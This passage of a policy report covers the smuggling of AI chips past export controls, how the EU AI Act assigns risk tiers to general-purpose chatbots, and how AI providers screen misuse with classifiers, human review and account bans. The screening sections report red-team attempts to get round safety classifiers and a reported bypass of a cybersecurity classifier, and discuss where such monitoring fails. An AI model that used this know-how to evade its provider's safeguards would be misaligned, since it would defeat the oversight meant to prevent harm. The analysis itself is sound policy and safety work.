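To fool the manufacturer's compliance team, the conspirators allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer claimed to store its servers. Surveillance cameras later recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers to prepare some of these replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. The broker Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three.

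Officials had reason to expect smugglers to deceive inspectors. Gregory Allen's 2025 testimony to a House committee cites a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before inspections. Earlier that year, The Information had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks.

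Prosecutors describe similar methods in other cases. In Florida, they charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. In another case, the department alleges that three defendants named Thai companies as the buyers of servers bound for China. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the October arrest of Greg Lui, a technology company owner accused of using false paperwork and shipping through third countries. Most of these allegations have not yet been tried.

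Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made an order-of-magnitude estimate that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried (CNAS 2023). Its later estimate for 2024 was far higher. The research organisation Epoch AI and the newsletter ChinaTalk have since estimated the total through the end of 2025. Both count in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

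| Estimate | Period | Median or central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two models to reach its figure. One started with the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, then scaled the number up to account for undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one sold. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of its grey-market model from CNAS. None of the estimates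 includes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, a practice the rules generally allowed at the time.

### More agents, less advice

BIS had very few people abroad to check on buyers. According to a House bill reproduced by Congress.wiki, it had 11 export control officers in foreign regions in 2025, and there were more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. BIS processed over 45,000 licence applications in 2024, so the checks equalled about 3 per cent of that number. Staff from other agencies do some of the checks, and GAO found in 2025 that trade promotion staff were checking firearms exports for BIS without guidance.

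The number of officers is rising. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that he wanted to increase it from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By 2026 BIS had 25 officers and wanted more than 65. For fiscal 2027 it requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The request would nearly double the agency's 2026 budget. Its funding had already roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but GAO found in June 2025 that it had no long-term workforce plan.

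Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, called earlier penalties "anemic" and said that officials had been rubber-stamping licences. Exporters, by contrast, complain about a lack of guidance. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not mention building up licensing, outreach or guidance in its statement on the budget request. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also finds the Commerce Department emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. BIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report* records 35,516 phone and email inquiries answered, 4,755 more than the year before, but the rise could also mean that exporters find the rules harder to follow. The system relies on sellers to notice suspicious orders, so enforcement is weaker when sellers do not understand the rules.

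### Why the controls failed

False statements appear in nearly every case. On paper, CATIC's machining centre, Cadence's front company and the Southeast Asian server buyer all looked to the authorities or the seller like plausible civilian customers. Licensing officers and compliance staff had little evidence beyond the paperwork, and checking it required a visit or a well-informed employee.

Resale through third countries makes a false end-use statement harder to catch, because the first buyer may be a real company with a warehouse. Resale was the main route for controlled goods to Russia after 2022 and for AI chips to China. The route can also start inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies based in the US leasing or selling advanced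 chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Governments have responded partly by controlling more destinations. The US Commerce Department has said that advanced chips bound for five more countries will need licences, with an exception tied to US headquarters, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over suspected chip diversion, according to WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025).

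Some sellers had little reason to ask questions. An honest answer about NUDT would have lost Cadence's sales staff a customer. For a distributor of cheap chips, an hour of research can cost more than the profit on the order. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a senior executive was involved in the scheme, which would mean the compliance team was working against part of its own management.

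Rare inspections and late penalties make these problems worse. A buyer who doesn't expect an inspection doesn't even need to set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. By the time Cadence and McDonnell Douglas paid their penalties, the buyers had had the goods for years, and the employees who made the sales may well have moved on. Other sellers also learn little from a five-year-old case about which sales to refuse now.

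Some of these causes don't apply to hosted AI models, which stay with the provider and so need no warehouse inspections. But customers can still resell access, and the provider has a financial incentive not to investigate paying customers.

### What the controls achieved

Smugglers' prices are the clearest evidence that the controls have some effect. Epoch puts grey-market prices in China at up to 1.5 to 2 times what manufacturers charge. One broker's chips, worth about $50 million at manufacturers' prices, sold for more than $103 million. CNAS argued in 2023 that curbing smuggling would be useful even if Chinese laboratories still got enough chips for large-scale training, because they would have to spend more to keep pace. A doubled price is a burden on a company with a fixed budget, though probably much less of one for a military programme.

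Epoch's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is only about as much as one US laboratory, xAI, had at the time. Without the controls, Chinese companies could have bought chips openly and in bulk.

Controls also stop or delay some sales, although these successes are seldom reported. Between 2000 and 2002 Commerce approved 70 per cent of licence applications for countries of concern, against 86 per cent for other countries. It refused some of the remaining 30 per cent and returned others to the exporter without a decision. In the Super Micro case, according to Epoch, BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment became public. Other exporters never apply, because they expect to be refused.

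An inspection can be useful even after the goods are gone. Commerce put 53 companies on its watch list after 81 unfavourable checks between 2000 and 2002, so that licensing officers would look harder at those companies' next orders. The effect was limited, since officials gave more weight to other information and could not name any closed enforcement case that had begun with such a check. Prosecutions probably reveal more, since catching a repeat smuggler can, as Epoch notes, expose years of earlier deals.

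### Why nobody knows the failure rate

Of the 676 Russia-related checks, 38 (5.6 per cent) had unfavourable results. If every check that inspectors could not complete also involved a violation, the figure would be 19.5 per cent. Neither figure measures the share of exports that are diverted. BIS tries to inspect suspicious shipments, which raises the rate, while any violation that a buyer conceals from inspectors lowers it. Staff also chose shipments in such different ways that it is hard to say which exports the 676 checks represent.

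Counting known smuggling has a similar problem, because nobody knows how much goes undetected. Reports and indictments covered nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If all those allegations were true and investigators had caught 80 per cent of the smuggling, the total would be about 375,000. If they had caught 10 per cent, it would be 3 million. Epoch used roughly that range of detection rates, with a median of 25 per cent, and discounted some of the allegations. It based the median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because it had no better data.

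It is also unclear which total to compare smuggled chips against. They may be a small share of all the chips US companies sell abroad and still make up a third of China's computing power. No count includes the buyers who gave up or the sellers who turned buyers away.

Governments have sometimes treated a lack of evidence of misuse as reassuring. In another 2004 report, GAO recommended a comprehensive review to find out whether buyers of cruise missile and drone technology were keeping to their conditions. The State Department replied that GAO had found no evidence of misuse to justify such an effort.

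Random inspections would give a better estimate of the violation rate. If officials inspected 300 randomly chosen shipments and found no violations, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent. That assumes they would recognise every violation. If staged goods and false records fooled them half the time, they could only conclude, with the same confidence, that the rate was below about 2 per cent. BIS would also have to use some of its inspections on ordinary-looking shipments, which is hard to justify when it cannot inspect all the suspicious ones.

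## Can a law assign a risk tier to a model with no fixed use?

Export officials try to find out what buyers actually do with a product. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, relies mostly on what the maker says the product is for, which is easier to check. This works for software built for one job. EU lawmakers have tried several ways to classify chatbots that people use for almost anything, and the current approach depends partly on draft guidelines.

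### The four tiers

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, such as software for sorting CVs or scoring exams, are legal but subject to extensive duties. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to make clear to users that they are AI. The Act puts almost no duties on the rest, such as spam filters.

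Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. AI that serves as a safety component in a product covered by those laws, such as a surgical robot, is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Annex III lists uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. It resembles an export control list, except that its entries describe uses instead of technical features. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add to it.

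The tiers cover nearly the opposite of what export catch-all rules do. Ranking job applicants is high-risk, but Annex III has no entry for weapons work. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

### Why intended purpose matters

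The Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as shown by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A tool sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk before any employer uses it. If an employer instead uses a scheduling tool to rank applicants, and that use was predictable, the Act calls it "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Providers of high-risk systems have to plan for such misuse, but it does not normally make a system high-risk.

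The definition is practical because providers have to test and document a high-risk system before they sell it, when there is no actual use to examine. Officials can also classify a system from its brochure without investigating customers, much as they can tell from a pump's data sheet whether a control list covers it.

The provider of a general-purpose chatbot may name no particular use, or may name hundreds. One recruiter's requests to it could fall into three of the AI Act's risk tiers. Drafting a job advertisement would fall into the lowest tier, ranking applicants into the high-risk tier, and judging their emotions from interview videos possibly into the banned tier. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that a system can change tiers when someone repurposes it, and that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can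 be harder to discern.

### The Council's 2022 clause

The Commission's original 2021 proposal was designed for systems with a stated purpose. In December 2022 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a negotiating position that dealt with general-purpose systems directly. Its Article 4b would have applied the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would later adapt, to any general-purpose system that might have a high-risk use.

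Article 4c exempted providers from these requirements if they explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. They had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if they had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that detected misuse, or learned of it from someone else, had to take proportionate measures to prevent further misuse.

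Article 4c resembles the knowledge standard in US export law, since under both a seller that knows misuse is likely cannot rely on paperwork. But the US test applies to a particular transaction and requires awareness of a high probability of a prohibited use, whereas Article 4c covered the provider's whole market and required only that the system might be misused.

The difference is large for a popular product. Suppose a provider has 100,000 business customers, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of using the chatbot for a high-risk purpose that the provider has excluded. No single customer has a high probability of misuse, so a test like the US one would allow every sale. Yet the provider should expect about ten misusers, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. Read literally, Article 4c would have denied the exception to almost any widely used chatbot. The clause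 mentioned the scale of misuse only as a factor in how the provider should respond.

Article 4c was weaker in another respect, because it required providers to act once they detected misuse or heard about it but did not expressly require them to look for it. US officials can treat wilful avoidance of facts as evidence of knowledge. An EU authority might have argued that a provider that chose not to look was not acting in good faith, but it would first have had to win that argument.

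Negotiators dropped Article 4c. The final Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models that apply regardless of use, and it assigns high-risk duties further along the supply chain.

### Who takes over the duties

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk legally becomes its provider. The deployer then has to manage risks, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The original company is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help the new provider, including with documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing.

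The original company owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is the closest thing in the final Act to Article 4c, but it is more generous to providers. The exemption does not depend on whether the company made the exclusion in good faith or expected customers to ignore it, and Article 25 does not require the company to act when they do.

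It is also unclear what counts as changing an intended purpose. A recruiter who pastes fifty CVs into a chat window and asks for the best five has not altered the software, but the effect on the applicants may be the same as that of a dedicated tool. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing the supply chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and allocating duties partly by who controls a risk, who can foresee it and who benefits.

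Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system without becoming its provider. They must follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. They must also keep its logs and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them, according to *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Because deployers must follow the instructions, their obligations again depend on what the provider wrote.

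Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk tier, even if Annex III lists its use, when the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives the example of software that classifies documents without assessing the case. The exemption never applies to profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work. Software that sorts CVs into folders by language might qualify, but software that scores the applicants almost certainly would not.

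Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must write down their assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. This gives officials a list of everyone who has claimed the exemption, whereas a US exporter that clears up a red flag usually does not have to tell BIS. However, a 2026 amendment removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry, so national authorities now have to request the assessment to learn why a provider thinks its system is exempt.

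### Paragraph 12

None of these provisions settles whether a general chatbot is already high-risk when it goes on sale. The European Commission proposed an answer on 19 May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under paragraph 12, a system that its provider presents as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" counts as high-risk if the provider's documents do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly when such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

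The documents include contracts, usage policies and advertising as well as the technical files. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the banned use. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the documents.

Paragraph 12 can be seen as closing a loophole. Without it, a company could advertise a chatbot for every office task, never mention recruitment, and earn money from recruiters while leaving the high-risk duties to them. Under the draft, failing to mention recruitment counts against the company, as does a disclaimer that its own sales team contradicts.

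But paragraph 12 also lets a provider avoid the high-risk tier by excluding high-risk uses in all its documents, without requiring it to block those uses or check whether customers comply. The exclusion doesn't make the model any less capable of ranking applicants. A provider that allows such uses but demands safeguards may be worse off. Anthropic's usage policy, for instance, sets conditions for some employment uses instead of banning them, so products sold under it would probably count as high-risk if the draft became final unchanged.

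The cost of the disclaimer depends on the provider's customers. A company that sells to schools, banks and employers would lose business by excluding every use in Annex III, and it might prefer to take on the duties for at least some products. A company that sells mainly to programmers would pay little more than legal fees. A provider that stays in the high-risk tier, meanwhile, could have to show that one chatbot is suitable for tasks as different as hiring, exam marking and asylum decisions. Most providers of general chatbots therefore have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses, so the second reading seems more realistic for them. How far customers follow these exclusions is a separate, empirical question.

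Paragraph 12 is also open to legal challenge. The Act ties intended purpose to what the provider specifies, and the draft itself places foreseeable misuse outside that purpose. A provider could argue that the Commission is treating silence as a specification. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines are not binding, but they would still influence enforcement. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance company's guide, predicts that national authorities will start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them should have its reasons on file.

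The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so as of early December, so paragraph 12 may still change.

### One candidate ranker, three terms of service

Suppose a recruitment agency gives a general chatbot standing instructions to score CVs out of ten and produce a shortlist. The agency uses this tool itself and does not sell it. Scoring people for jobs is profiling, so the Article 6(3) exemption does not apply. The table shows who would have which duties if the high-risk rules already applied and authorities followed the draft guidelines.

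| The chatbot company's terms | What the company owes | What the agency owes |
|---|---|---|
| Customers may use the chatbot for any lawful business task | A provider's duties for a high-risk system | A deployer's duties under Article 26 |
| All Annex III uses are forbidden, and the manual, advertising and contracts consistently repeat this | No high-risk duties, and no duty to help the agency comply | A provider's duties as well as a deployer's |
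| The terms forbid ranking applicants, but the website advertises "shortlists in seconds" | A provider's duties, because the advertising undermines the exclusion | A deployer's duties, and it may be in breach of contract |

If the company's terms are broad, the chatbot was already high-risk before the agency bought it, so the agency does not become the provider merely by using it for hiring. It would become the provider if it put its own name on the chatbot or changed it so much that the company's original assessment no longer held.

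A consistent exclusion moves almost all the legal duties to the agency. It would have to document and test a system that it did not build, with no right under Article 25(2) to the company's help. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but a company that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign one. An agency that wants to comply would probably give up the ranker and buy a purpose-built hiring tool, which would mean the exclusion had worked. If the agency ignores the law, applicants have no practical protection until an authority finds out.

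The choice of terms can also change who investigates. The Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so it would generally supervise the company under the broad terms. If the agency becomes the provider, a national authority supervises the ranker instead.

The table would also be different if the agency bought access to the bare model and wrote its own ranking software. The agency would then be the provider from the start, because it would have developed an AI system and put it into service itself, and the wording of the terms would matter much less.

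### The postponed dates

None of the high-risk duties in the table apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to begin.

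One reason was that the technical standards were late. Companies that follow official European standards can presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to an updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

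A high-risk system that goes on sale before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A traditional exam-scoring program might go unchanged for years, while a chatbot company may replace the underlying model every few months. Replacing the model looks like a significant change, but the amendment does not address this.

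### The ban on nudification apps

The same amendment handles a harmful use differently, through a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. The Act now prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

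For deployers this is an ordinary end-use rule, which they break only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Someone who uses a poorly protected image generator to draw landscapes does not break it, even if the generator produces a prohibited image by accident.

Providers face a broader test. They may not sell a system intended to make such material, and the ban also covers a general image generator if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome, allowing for foreseeable misuse, so forbidding nude images in the terms of service would not be enough. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

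The amendment's recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers that keep control of their systems, for example by offering them through a website, may also need ways to track and report misuse. The Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for the ban, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

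Like Article 4c, the ban makes providers responsible for foreseeable misuse and for correcting misuse that comes to light. It also avoids much of the trouble with Article 4c's wording, because it applies based on what the system does rather than on whether some customer might misuse it. A regulator can test an image generator without knowing who its customers are, by trying a few hundred prompts and counting the failures.

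The same method would be harder to apply to hiring. A provider can block nude images of real people with little effect on most customers, and a filter can often detect these images from their content alone, though it can't detect whether the person consented. A ranked list of names looks much the same whether the user is a recruiter, a sports coach or a teacher casting a school play. Blocking every such list would stop many harmless uses, and blocking only the recruiter's would require information about what the list was for.

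## What can a provider learn about how its model is used?

A company that hosts an AI model handles every request its customers make. In use screening, the provider checks accounts, requests and patterns of activity for prohibited uses. Screening works best when the request itself is clearly dangerous, such as a request for ransomware. It works much less well for the AI Act's high-risk uses, such as hiring, because most of the facts that make those uses risky don't appear in the conversation.

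### From sign-up to suspension

Screening starts with account details, which typically include an email address, a payment method and a rough location. Business customers also give a company name. A provider can use these details to link several accounts to one person, or to see that a user is in a country it does not serve. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists being in an unsupported country as one of the grounds for a ban. Account details do not always establish who the user is, which is why Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June 2026.

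A provider can learn even less about purpose from account details. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) lists know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity and business, as a requirement for enforcing any ban on high-stakes applications. Such a check could show that a customer is a recruitment agency. But the agency might use the model only to write job advertisements and answer emails, so the provider would still have to look at its requests.

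Software does most of the monitoring. A classifier is a smaller AI system that scores each request, and often the model's answer, for signs of a prohibited use. It can read either the text or the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Both kinds can work fast enough to block an answer before the user sees it. A classifier can detect a request for code that breaks into a server, but not whether the person asking owns the server.

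Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a provider that checks each interaction and then discards it will miss the pattern. Stored activity can also expose stolen credentials, for instance when activity on a bank's account no longer matches the bank's usual use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. It covers violence and self-harm, where typically no single message reveals what the user intends.

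People then check some of what the software flags. In OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, a blocked answer triggers an automated review, followed by human review when needed. A reviewer with access to the records can read the whole exchange, look up the customer's business and ask for an explanation, much as a pump seller does after a red flag. Human review is the slowest and most intrusive form of screening.

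Finally, the provider decides what to do about the account. Anthropic may warn a user, slow or limit their access, suspend them or close the account. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests restricting users who often trigger safety monitors. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model. These milder steps make sense when the evidence of misuse is weak, because an honest user loses much less by getting a weaker answer than by losing the account.

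### Uses visible in the text and uses visible only in context

Child abuse images are the clearest example of a use that a provider can identify from content alone, because a file that matches a known illegal image is evidence whatever the user's purpose. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

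With most other material, the same request can belong to different risk tiers:

| What the provider can read | A lower-risk context | A higher-risk context |
|---|---|---|
| "Rank these fifty CVs" | A careers teacher shows pupils how recruiters think | An agency decides whom to interview |
| "Assess this person's bank statements" | An adviser helps a client plan a budget | A lender decides whether to make a loan |
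| "Mark these essays" | A tutor gives feedback on practice work | A college decides who graduates |
| "Find the weaknesses in this server" | A company tests its own system | An intruder prepares an attack |

Most legal high-risk categories resemble the first three rows because legislators wrote them around decisions about people. The harm occurs when somebody loses a job, a loan or a place at college, and the employer, lender or college usually decides that after the conversation ends. The conversation itself contains ordinary material, such as a CV or a bank statement, that millions of people have honest reasons to paste into a chatbot.

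The safeguards are just as hard for a provider to see. Anthropic's current usage policy covers anyone who uses its models to screen or rank job candidates, even if the applicants never see the output. A qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. A recruiter who meets both requirements may send the same requests as one who meets neither. The policy also exempts internal analysis that is not the final recommendation, and the use of a fixed rule that leaves no room for the model's judgement. For insurance claims, the need for human review can depend on the outcome, because an insurer may pay a claim in full without review but may not refuse one without it.

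AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software, could make some of this context visible to the provider. If the agency connects a model to its hiring system and lets it send the rejection emails, the decision appears in the provider's records. The provider still could not tell whether a manager had read the applications first.

A provider may be unable to tell the purpose of a request even when its text looks alarming. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A classifier that blocks every request about toxins or growing viruses therefore also blocks medical research, while one that allows them all may help a weapons programme that describes its work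 as medicine.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When a prohibited use is rare, even an accurate screening system flags mostly innocent people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider has 10 million accounts and 1,000 of them are used for a prohibited purpose. Its screening catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It would then correctly flag 950 accounts and wrongly flag about 50,000.

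- Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- Wrong flags: 9,999,000 × 0.005 = about 50,000

Only about one flagged account in 54 is a real case. Closing every flagged account would remove the 950 real cases but also some 50,000 honest customers. Having reviewers spend ten minutes on each flag instead would take about 8,500 hours, or roughly five years of one person's work.

A second check removes most of the wrong flags if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose it is equally accurate and the provider acts only when both checks flag an account. About 902 of the 950 correct flags remain, but only about 250 of the 50,000 wrong ones, so 78 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. One reviewer could review the remaining flags in about five weeks. But the provider now misses 98 of the 1,000 prohibited users instead of 50.

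It is hard to make the second check independent of the first, since two classifiers that learned from the same examples may both misjudge the same nursing student who asks about lethal doses. If the second check repeated half of the first one's mistakes, about 25,000 wrong flags would remain, and fewer than 4 per cent of flags would be correct. A different kind of evidence, such as the customer's business records or a month of past activity, is more likely to clear the student.

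*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found some support for mixing methods. It tested Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons against attempts to get round them. Scores from a text classifier matched those from a simple classifier that read the model's activations less closely than they matched those from another text classifier. Combining the two methods also let fewer attacks through than using either one alone.

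Rarity is less of a problem for detecting use in hiring. If 200,000 of the 10 million accounts ranked job applicants, a classifier with the same accuracy would correctly flag 190,000 of them and wrongly flag 49,000 other accounts. But a correct flag would show only that an account ranks applicants, which is legal. The provider would still not know which of those 190,000 accounts had skipped the human review.

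### What deployed classifiers catch and block

Companies publish more about how often their classifiers trigger than about how often the classifiers are right. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. A first stage that uses little compute passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. An earlier version had refused 0.38 per cent.

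The study does not separate correct flags from false ones. Even if every flag were false, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.05 per cent, a tenth of the rate in the invented example. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the study's is per query and the example's is per account. If false alarms occurred at random at the study's rate, an honest customer who sent 1,000 queries would have a 39 per cent chance of triggering at least one. A provider that closed accounts after a single flag would therefore lose many of its busiest honest customers.

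The evidence on missed cases comes from tests in which outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the final system. They found one serious weakness, but no method that got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. This suggests that a determined attacker would need considerable time and skill. The share of harmful requests the system catches in ordinary use remains unknown, because nobody knows how many pass unnoticed.

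Anthropic accepted many more false alarms for Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. It set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, which it calls a safety margin. The safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. They blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions in a small independent test by seconds0 that month. That result depends heavily on the mix of subjects, because Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

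By August, Anthropic had rewritten the biology classifier's rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic also runs verification programmes that give approved professionals looser safeguards.

By contrast, Anthropic made its cybersecurity classifier stricter after Amazon researchers reported a way round it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new version blocks that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding work. The 99 per cent figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks unknown techniques. An earlier OpenAI test had a similar weakness. Nerdschalk reports that in 2025 two of the company's models declined 98.7 per cent of risky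 biology prompts in a simulation, which did not account for users who try new prompts after a refusal.

Setting a classifier to catch more harmful requests usually means it also flags more harmless ones. At one setting, a research classifier called CT0 caught 88.9 per cent of 2,000 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of 210 harmless ones (*CT0*, 2026). A more sensitive setting caught 95.5 per cent but wrongly flagged 16.2 per cent. The harmless requests came from a set designed to look suspicious, so the false-alarm rate should be lower on ordinary traffic.

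These figures all concern weapons, hacking or openly harmful requests, and none measures whether a provider can detect a lender or employer that ignores the conditions on a high-risk use.

### Eleven million bans

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) records 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These bans cover harmful uses as well as breaches of the company's terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Anthropic does not break them down by use, so outsiders cannot tell how many involved weapons and how many involved, for example, automated sign-ups. It also does not report the total number of accounts alongside these figures, so the rise could reflect more users, more abuse, better detection or stricter rules.

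Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are mistaken. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3 per cent of appeals. In the next six months it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11 per cent. Reviewers may have become more generous, or the company may have banned more people by mistake.

The overturned bans were only 0.4 per cent of all bans, because few banned users appeal. If the users who did not appeal had been innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been wrong. The real number is probably lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But some innocent users will have given up or moved to another company instead of appealing.

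A provider learns nothing from appeals about prohibited users it never flagged. Randomly auditing unflagged accounts could help, just as random inspections would help export officials. But in the invented example, the first check leaves only 50 prohibited users among about 9.95 million unflagged accounts, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 200,000 customers, on average, to find one.

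### What the provider cannot see

Some contracts limit how much a provider can screen. OpenAI's *Your data* says that the company keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days by default, but that approved business customers can have their prompts and the model's answers left out. Under such a zero-retention contract, software can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider has no stored content to compare with later requests. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

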